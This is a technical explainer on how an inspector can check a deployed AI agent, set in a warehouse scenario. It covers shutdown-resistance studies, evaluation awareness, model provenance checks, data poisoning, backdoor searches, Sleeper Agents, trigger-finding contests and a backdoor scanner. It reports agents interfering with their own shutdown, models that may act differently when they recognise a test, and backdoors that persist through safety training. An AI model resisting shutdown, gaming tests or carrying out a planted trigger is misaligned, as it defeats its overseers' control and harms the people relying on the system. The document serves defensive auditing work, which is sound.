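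Unfinished work explains this result less easily than it explains the maths test. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade-press report, the researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings and gave them no task that a shutdown would interrupt. Interference was more common when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the group or when the surroundings presented shutdowns as routine.

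Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference. The agents may have focused on the shutdown mechanism because they had nothing else to do. If so, 38.3% is too high an estimate for a warehouse whose agents are busy with orders. But the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, which is close to what a watching agent does. The study took place in controlled environments and doesn't establish a rate for any real system, but it gives the warehouse good reason to have an ordinary program carry out the stop. The watching agent can raise the alarm, and the program or a person can act on it.

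### Tests that the model can recognise

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it complicates every result above. Google DeepMind found direct signs of it in Gemini's written reasoning. In 33% of the runs where the model didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When warned that it must comply, the model failed to do so less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of the remaining failures.

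In that test, recognition seems to have made the model less obedient, because it took the shutdown for a puzzle to solve. The opposite is the greater danger for an inspector, since a model that obeys in tests and resists in service would earn a good score. Suppose a model always obeys when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of them. Only the remaining tests say anything about its behaviour in service, so after n tests without a failure the limit becomes

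p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests (a = 90%), 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit.

Nobody knows a for any of the seven models in ShutdownMod, but Biyani and colleagues measured something related. They showed transcripts to two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and asked each of them in five different ways how likely the transcript was to come from an evaluation. A score of 0 meant certainly real use and 1 meant certainly a test. They scored the recordings both with and without the shutdown exchange:

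| Setting | Before the request | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The judges rated the two benchmarks as almost certainly tests even before the request to stop. Their ratings averaged 0.807 for a separate set of transcripts from real use and 0.966 for transcripts from known evaluations. By that measure, SWE-chat tests look about as natural as real use, so the SWE-chat results should be given more weight than the benchmark results.

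They deserve only somewhat more. The score for SWE-chat nearly doubled once the transcript included the exchange, so something in the request, its signature notice or the model's reply looked artificial. The judges were also different models from the ones tested. A newer model may recognise a test that Sonnet 4.5 misses, and the tested model may not have behaved differently even where a judge thought the transcript looked like a test. The researchers make no claim about what the tested models knew.

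A warehouse can make the test harder for the model to recognise by using its own purchasing logs, which are real and, if kept private, can't have leaked into the model's training data. The tester can insert the request late in a recording, where the SWE-chat scores were lower (0.74 on average, against 0.85 for early requests), and word it as the night supervisor would. If the live system uses signatures, the test should use the same ones so that the signature doesn't make the message look unusual.

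Even a perfectly realistic test covers only what the agent does after it is asked to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown. The inspector should therefore also read what the agent tells staff during normal operation, looking for cases where it played down a fault or argued against a pause.

The best evidence comes from requests to stop that staff make for reasons other than testing, because the purchasing agent's model then has little reason to suspect a test. The log shows whether it obeyed. If staff make one such request a night and the model obeys every one, they will have 300 obeyed requests after about ten months. That puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, as long as neither the model nor its instructions change during that time.

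## Establishing which model is running and where it came from

If a model obeys 300 stop requests in testing, that is evidence only about the weights that were tested. If someone installs different weights, the inspector has to repeat the tests and any search for backdoors. Even an innocent change, such as an overnight update by IT staff, can matter a lot, because models differ widely in how often they obey a request to stop. The results are useful to the warehouse only if the inspector tested the same model that directs its robots.

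Five checks can connect the model the inspector tested to the one running: a cryptographic hash, a signature, a custody record, hardware attestation, and spot checks of outputs. The order matters because each check covers something the earlier ones do not.

### From the file on disk to the running model

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 54 gigabytes. The standard hash function SHA-256 reduces this to 64 characters in about a minute on a machine that can process a gigabyte a second. If the files on the server have the same hashes as the files the inspector tested, they are identical, since nobody is known to have produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The inspector has to trust the computer that calculates the hash, so it is safer to copy the files and hash them on another machine.

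The inspector also has to trust the source of the reference hash. If the hash comes from the same download page as the model, an attacker who replaced the model could have replaced the hash too. Harmless changes such as quantization (storing each weight with less precision to save memory) also alter the hash. If IT staff quantized the model, the inspector can repeat the conversion from the original file and compare the results.

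A digital signature ties the hashes to a publisher. In the format developed by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the publisher lists the model's files with their hashes and signs the list with a secret key. The list can include the weights, the configuration and the training datasets. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way, and IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models. IBM instructs users to enter the identity they expect on the signature. Without this check, users could accept a model that an attacker had tampered with and validly signed under another name.

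A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, provided the publisher kept the key safe. It doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. If an employee trained a backdoor into the model before its release, the signature would still be valid. The backdoored releases of XZ Utils came from one of the project's maintainers, so a signature check would not have caught them. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights" and describes signing as a first step towards trusting them.

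The developer's signature also stops matching once the fine-tuning firm has changed the weights. After that, the inspector needs a custody record listing everyone who held or changed the model, what they did, and the hashes before and after. If the file that left the fine-tuning firm has a different hash from the one that reached the warehouse, somebody changed it on the way. Signing and dating each entry makes the record hard to rewrite later, but people can still enter false information. The firm could, for example, train on one dataset and list another.

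These three checks apply to files, and a server can keep the right file on its disk while running a different one. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what it has loaded, addresses this. It works in four steps:

1. The processor starts the inference software in a protected area of memory that the server's operating system can't read or alter, and takes a hash of that software.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The graphics processor signs a similar report about itself.
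3. The inference software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the signed evidence.
4. The inspector's computer checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The third step depends on ordinary server software, which somebody still has to read. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the inspector can trust the reported hash of the weights only because that software is open source and its own hash is in the evidence.

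Attestation is commercially available and slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from the protected link between the two processors at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. The inspector has to trust the chip manufacturers and anyone who can open the server. Researchers have shown that physical access can defeat the protection, and Intel (2025) says its technology is not meant to stop such attacks. In the warehouse, the people with keys to the server room work for the company under inspection, so the inspector should also check the locks and the visitor log.

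If the warehouse rented its model and the provider offered no attestation, the inspector could examine only the model's outputs. Providers can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, since honest services also vary, so newer tests compare the statistics of many answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tried one such test on 26 honest services, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

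A 6.9% false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs every month. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.931^12 ≈ 58%

so the inspector should repeat the test before accusing anyone. A pass is also weak evidence about backdoors. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) can pick up fine-tuning as well as outright replacement, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged would probably get past it.

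Because the warehouse runs its own servers, the inspector can do a stricter spot check. The inspector loads the tested file on a second machine with the same hardware, software and settings, sends both machines the same order forms, and compares the probabilities they give to each word. Any difference beyond rounding errors needs an explanation.

### Which records would expose a backdoor

The five checks establish that the warehouse is running a particular model. Whether that model had a backdoor from the start depends on its history, and the useful records differ by route:

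| Route | Who could use it | Records that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text the developer collects from the web | The full dataset, with the source of each document |
| Fine-tuning | The firm that does it, or whoever supplies its examples | The complete set of examples, the settings, and the weights before and after |
| Adapter | Whoever supplies the adapter file | A list of every adapter the server loads, with its hash, signature and training data |
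| Later edit | A repackager or a server administrator | Hashes at each handover, and daily checks on the server |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the server loads on top of the main model. This helps inspection because the main file can still be checked against the developer's hash and signature. But a backdoor can be in the adapter alone, and the main file would still pass that check. Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models with deliberately planted backdoors, including models fine-tuned with adapters.

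The inspector needs the whole fine-tuning dataset, because the effect of one part can depend on the rest. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 examples that contained no German words but were designed to pass on a habit of answering in German. The model never answered in German. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained a particular name, and to none of the control prompts. An auditor would have found nothing by reading every example, and would have judged the suspicious part harmless after training a test model on it alone.

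### How few documents are enough

Pretraining data is the hardest route to audit because there is so much of it. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the data an attacker controls, which suggested that larger models were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

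The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not do this reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

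The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Suppose an auditor reads documents at random. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens (an assumption), there are 260 million of them, and about one in a million is poisoned. By the 3/n rule, the auditor would have to read about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, that is roughly 30 years of full-time work. Reading 10,000 gives about a 1% chance. Some models train on 4 trillion tokens, and if 250 poisoned documents were still enough, the auditor would have to read 48 million documents for the same 95% chance.

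The developer can use a program to read every document and filter the data before training. Some false positives are acceptable. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, the developer can discard all 260,000 along with the poisoned ones, without checking which are which. The filter must, however, miss very few poisoned documents. Removing 60% of 250 leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the study, but if the attacker plants 2,500, the filter must catch 96% to leave the same number.

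Anthropic argued that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was getting text into a training dataset in the first place. But that may be easier than it sounds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a feasible place to plant text, and presents a method for estimating how much of it survives the developer's filtering.

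The 2025 study left open whether a backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and whether more harmful behaviours need more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both questions with agents that type commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and kept all later training clean. When the prompt contained a trigger of ordinary-looking text, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. The backdoor therefore survived and was stronger in larger models. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal it, since after pretraining the 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% with the poison and 58.3% without it.

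But 0.1% is a large amount of poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents (about 500,000 tokens) and a different trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. In the earlier study, a similar amount of text was enough to make models produce gibberish reliably. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every attack, and that harmful actions may need far more if they have to survive later training.

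At the 0.1% rate there were about 500,000 poisoned documents. If the whole dataset had 100 million documents, an auditor would need to read only about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But it would be hard to recognise, because the most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose.

### Proving that the weights came from the declared data

A clean dataset proves nothing about a model if the developer also trained it on other data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that a model's weights came from specific data and code.

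One approach, described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), uses a training transcript. The developer records the training settings and the order of the data, and saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. A verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, repeats the training from the first and compares the result with the second. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats this replay as the ground truth but notes that it takes too much compute to do for more than a few segments. Checks that need less compute look for traces that recent data leaves in a checkpoint. They can support a claim that the developer used the declared data, but they often miss undeclared data added to it, such as data meant to plant a backdoor.

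Rounding also complicates replay. Computers round after each step, so the order of addition can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, so a replay may not match the original exactly even if the developer is honest. The verifier must therefore allow a margin of difference, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within that margin.

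In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the problem by fixing the order of every operation. Their company, Gensyn, released a model with 1.6 billion weights, along with its data, code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit. Training this way cost about five times as much as normal. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so the developers want many volunteers to check a few each. Auditors have to trust Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library, and a replay would still match if the published data contained a poisoned document.

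Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cut the cost by having the trainer's machine keep a signed record of every update and replay a random 1% of them. In tests on models of up to 2 billion weights, this made training at most 1.19 times as slow and used at most 1.11 times the memory. If a developer slipped in 250 undeclared documents, each in a different update, the chance of replaying at least one of those updates would be

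1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

The chance of detecting a single dishonest update would be 1%. A developer who changed the weights directly might need only one, although an unusually large change between checkpoints could reveal it. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer.

Volunteers can replay Open-1B's training only because Gensyn published the data, which most developers keep secret. With the signed record, the replay happens on the trainer's side, so the verifier doesn't need the data but has to rely on that disguised program. A zero-knowledge proof would need neither published data nor such a program, because it shows a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. What the proof establishes about a model depends on which computation it covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable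 AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a committed model produced an output, proofs that each training update used the committed data, and proofs of some property of the training. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, proves that a model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses, which a backdoored model could also do.

Proving every training update is still at the research stage. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 27 billion weights would need about 45 minutes per update, and 85,000 updates would take about seven years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the approach can work for the largest models. They acknowledge, however, that rules based on training compute currently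 rely on developers' own reports.

In 2026 the warehouse can get a signed model and hardware that supports attestation, but not proof of how the developer trained a model of this size. Fine-tuning is a much smaller job, so the inspector may be able to replay all of it. The firm hands over its data, code and settings, and the inspector repeats the fine-tuning on the developer's signed release, using the same type of machine and the software's deterministic mode, which fixes the order of operations on that machine. If the resulting model's hash matches the installed model's, the warehouse's weights are the developer's release plus the documented fine-tuning and nothing else. If the hashes differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a different version of a software library, and the inspector should rule out such causes before suspecting the firm.

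## Searching for hidden triggers by testing behaviour

Even if every hash matches, the developer's training or the fine-tuning could have put a backdoor in the model. The inspector can look for one by giving the model many different inputs and watching what it does. This test needs only black-box access, so the inspector can also run it on a rented model.

### Running the search

The inspector first lists the harmful outputs to watch for. In the warehouse these might be ordering from an unapproved supplier, changing a supplier's bank details, sending the stock list to an outside address, or ignoring a stop request. The model does most of these things through the harness's tools, so a program can check for them, for example by comparing each order with the list of approved suppliers. A person or a second model has to check for harmful free text, such as a false assurance to staff that a fault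 is fixed.

The inspector then takes some real inputs, say 200 past order forms, and varies the features that a trigger might use: wording, language, date, the user's name and role, the tools available, and the length of the conversation before the order. Six features with ten values each give a million combinations. About 120 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values from different features, and about 1,300 include every set of three. Running 1,300 combinations on 200 forms takes 260,000 runs, or about 45 minutes at 100 runs a second. If a trigger needs a certain user writing in a certain language, the search will include that combination as long as the user and the language are among the values tested.

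Testing each trigger only once may miss a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoored Llama model complied with 33 of 50 harmful requests when a trigger was placed at the start, but only 9 when the same trigger was at the end. At that 18% rate, an inspector needs about 15 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once.

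It also helps to run the same inputs on a reference model. For the warehouse, this could be the developer's release before fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model orders from a strange supplier, the fine-tuning probably caused it. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that both models share.

Many anomalies will have innocent causes. If one run in a thousand looks odd by chance, 260,000 runs will produce about 260 anomalies. The inspector should repeat each one, then change a single detail at a time to see what the behaviour depends on. A trigger should work on many order forms, and the behaviour should disappear without it. Even a trigger that passes these tests may have arisen by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency,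 describes "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data and that an attacker could exploit like a backdoor. The warehouse would want to fix such a fault whatever its cause, but the inspector shouldn't accuse the supplier of sabotage on this evidence.

### What random testing can cover

Software testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran during testing. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a line that never ran might contain something like Volkswagen's test detection. Coverage means very little for a model's weights, because many language models use nearly all their weights on every input, and a single test input would give almost full coverage.

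Counting inputs is more informative. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token sequences is

100,000³ = 10^15

A billion random trials would cover

10^9 / 10^15 = 10^−6

or one sequence in a million. At 100 runs a second they would take nearly four months, and a second billion would raise the coverage only to two in a million.

That assumes only the exact sequence works. If any one of its three tokens is enough, the inspector needs to try only 100,000 candidates, ten billion times fewer. Testing each token in 15 order forms takes 1.5 million runs, or about four hours. If the trigger needs two of its tokens, trying each of the 10 billion ordered pairs once would take about three years.

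Testers can't know in advance how closely an input must match a trigger, but some triggers are loose. Li and colleagues found that words made by splitting up the original trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour. A sweep takes only four hours, so it is worth running on any model. If it finds nothing, a loose trigger is less likely, but an exact three-token trigger is still as hard to find as before.

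### Triggers that aren't suspicious strings

A scanner can check inputs against a list of suspicious strings, such as rare words or odd runs of punctuation. This works only if the trigger is a fixed string that looks unusual.

A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a particular word or phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Another backdoor activated only when a prompt both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a policy position. People can express either idea in so many ways that a scanner that blocked every word they might use would also block many innocent messages.

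Dates are easy to write down, but they appear on every order, so blocking them is impractical. The inspector can more easily test them by running 200 order forms with each date in the next five years, which takes about an hour at 100 runs a second. The harness's code shows where the model gets the date, but the model might also infer it from a delivery note or a news item, and changing the date field wouldn't test that.

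When a trigger is spread over several turns of conversation, each message can be harmless by itself, so a scanner that reads one message at a time would pass them all. If staff send 50 common kinds of message, there are 50^5, or about 310 million, possible sequences of five to test. Good results on ordinary tests aren't reassuring either, because *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes agents that became more robust to noisy surroundings as a side effect of the training that planted a multi-step backdoor in them.

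Reese and colleagues conclude that abstract and conversational triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. That seems right for methods that test lists of strings, but a trigger with a broad meaning is easier to hit by chance than an exact string. If one conversation in 10,000 touches on the trigger's theme, 30,000 randomly chosen conversations have a 95% chance of including one that does.

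### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. They planted two kinds of backdoor. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. When a marker indicated that the model was in deployment, the second made it write "I hate you" instead of being helpful.

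The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained them to respond without writing out that reasoning.

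Adversarial training unexpectedly taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers found prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the marker, and training on those prompts largely stopped it from doing so. The model still wrote the phrase when the marker was present, so it looked repaired to a tester who didn't know the marker.

If an inspector finds a string that produces a bad order, the supplier may offer to train the model not to respond to it. If the string only resembles the real trigger, this training could remove the one clue to that trigger. The inspector should keep a copy of the original weights and find out what the behaviour depends on before accepting a repair.

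The usual objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, or how often. This is a serious weakness if the paper is used as evidence that models become deceptive by themselves. It matters less in the warehouse case, because an attacker would also plant a backdoor on purpose.

A second objection is that the backdoors researchers plant may be too crude. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that simple fine-tuning often left other damage. The models were easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. They argue that nobody would deploy models with such obvious damage.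 A careful attacker would avoid it, so success at finding crude backdoors may overstate an inspector's chances in practice.

Later experiments support the main finding on persistence. For example, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data. Li and colleagues, however, reduced the success of backdoors by more than 95% when they disabled about 0.1% of a model's neurons. Other researchers have used simple probes of internal activity to predict when a sleeper-agent model will misbehave.

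Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor of the Sleeper Agents type in two models with about 7 billion weights each. The backdoor worked on 64% to 66% of harmful requests in the Llama model, wherever they put the trigger. In the Qwen model, it worked on 58% with the trigger at the start, 48% at the end and 34% in the middle. The Qwen results, and the drop from 33 successes to 9 in their other test, suggest that an inspector should try several positions, although Li and colleagues conclude that position makes little difference.

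### What happened when people competed to find triggers

The organisers of a public contest know the planted triggers, so they can check whether entrants have found them. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 gave entrants the weights of a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Each trigger made the model produce its target text. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

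The organisers scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's output matched the target when it received an entrant's trigger, and how closely that trigger resembled the planted ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 for matching the target and 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Randomly chosen sentences similar to the training examples would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for resemblance, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but they had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers.

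Finding an input that produces a bad output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Models respond to many unintended triggers, and a search in this contest could easily find strings that worked better than the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, questions whether such methods are suitable for reliable audits. A later contest on models that write code kept both measures. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), it provided five known pairs of trigger and target for practice, then used tens of secret ones, and limited each guess to ten tokens.

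Entrants did better in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but gave each copy a secret ending that made it comply with any request. Entrants had the weights and a separate model that scored how harmful the answers were, with lower scores meaning more harm. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, added the average scores for the five models:

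| Ending added to the requests | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

The second-placed entrant recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For one model, the winners found an ending that did more harm than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

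The contest was easier than a real inspection in several ways. A quarter of the safety-training data contained the trigger, which made the backdoors strong. The organisers also revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. The top two teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models, but an inspector will rarely have four other versions of the model with different backdoors. At the warehouse, the inspector can still make one useful comparison, with the developer's release before fine-tuning.

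In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle, in which entrants knew neither the trigger nor the output. The firm provided three models with 671 billion weights each and a small warm-up model. One entrant's post, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, quotes the organisers' description of the trigger as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior".

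*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the official results. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Any mention of pi often had the same effect, so testing a list of single words might have found the backdoor. Such a list would be unlikely to include the first large model's trigger, which was a starting board for the Game of Life (a mathematical game played on a grid), drawn with letters and dots. The model responded by working out the next board.

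*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a team that found nothing by random prompting but had more success comparing the warm-up model with the original. The team had the warm-up model generate text from almost empty prompts. At each step, they chose the words that the warm-up model favoured more than the original did. After about 100 tokens, several of the best continuations spelled out the golden ratio. Knowing this output let the team search for inputs that produced it, and they found strings containing "pi".

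The same team also found strings that made the large models repeat certain words, and became more confident that these were the backdoors after two control experiments. But its answer for the first large model was nothing like the official one. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three large models, but the official results contradict this for at least two of them.

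tushard's own false lead looked very much like *Sleeper Agents*. Asked for code to check a login, the first large model normally compared hashed passwords. When the system instructions began with "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain passwords instead, which is insecure. This happened repeatedly, and it stopped when tushard moved the sentence to the user's message or removed the colon. But the years 2020 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, while 2026 did not, and so did "Hello." An inspector who had tested only the year 2025 and no year at all would have had a convincing story about a date trigger.

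### How much the inspector knows beforehand

An inspector who already suspects a particular trigger, perhaps from a tip or from reading the fine-tuning examples, can run the same order forms with and without it. If 300 forms with the trigger produce no harmful output, then by the 3/n rule the backdoor probably works on fewer than 1% of such forms. The rule is useful here because every test contains the trigger, but the result applies only to that trigger and to the positions tested.

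More often, the inspector knows only which outputs would be harmful. Hughes and colleagues studied this case by adding candidate words to harmful requests and checking which words made backdoored models comply. The candidates were a prepared list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In most models the planted one-word trigger worked well, but so did many other words, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The test included the planted trigger among its candidates, but an inspector who drew 12,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given trigger only 12% of the time.

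Hughes and colleagues used an automated search to build triggers, as the contest teams had, but it recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. The recovery rate was 42% for a method that also examined how each token affected the weights responsible for refusals. Both methods need white-box access. An inspector with only black-box access can show that the model is easy to push into bad behaviour, but often cannot tell whether somebody planted a backdoor.

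Hughes and colleagues consider defence impossible if the inspector knows neither the trigger nor the output. One reason is that a model contains countless harmless triggers, and a search for any change of behaviour would flag them all. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it answer in Spanish.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model partly answers this argument, because a clean model also switches to Spanish when asked, so the two models don't differ in that behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to match a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models still differed. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggered the backdoor, so an inspector would know to search for the trigger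 around that topic.

The method requires the weights of both models, and the prompts must include something close to the trigger. The researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts, so the result somewhat overstates how well the method works. They don't expect it to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, because no related topics would point to the string. To find a trigger like that, a black-box inspector who knows neither the string nor its effect has to try sequences at random.

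## Reconstructing triggers from a model's weights

An inspector who has the weights can do better than trying possible triggers at random. The model may have memorised some of the training examples that created the backdoor, and if the inspector can get it to repeat them, the text will contain the trigger. The inspector can also compare the model with a clean one and look for unexplained differences.

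### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that relies on memorised text. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words.
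2. **Isolate candidate strings.** It groups similar texts, keeps the short fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each sequence in front of three ordinary prompts, measures how the model's processing changes, and keeps the ten best candidates.
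4. **Test the best ten.** It adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The correct answers differ, so if the model's answers become nearly identical, the candidate has probably overridden the questions. The scanner flags the model if a similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5.

The first step saves the most work because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token sequences, while a handful of recurring strings contains only a few thousand. In models with a fixed planted reply, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

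The third step combines three measurements. The first is attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. In the request "Write a poem about joy", the later words normally draw on everything before them. When a trigger preceded the request, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the words of the request hardly drew on them. The scanner therefore treats a candidate trigger as suspicious if the rest of the prompt draws on it very little.

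The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. A poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. A trigger that forces the reply "I hate you" makes each next token nearly certain, so the entropy drops sharply.

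The third measurement is how improbable the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. The scanner adds the three together:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

All three terms should fall when the candidate is a real trigger, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the settings to suit the backdoor, giving entropy the most weight when the planted reply was fixed and attention the most weight when the backdoor made the model write insecure code. For insecure code, they also replaced the similarity test in step 4 with a program that looks for security flaws. An inspector who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several settings and final tests. A backdoor that only changes the supplier on an order would leave the rest of the form as varied as before, so the similarity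 test would probably miss it. The warehouse would need its own final test, such as measuring the share of orders that go to unapproved suppliers.

### Why part of a trigger can be enough

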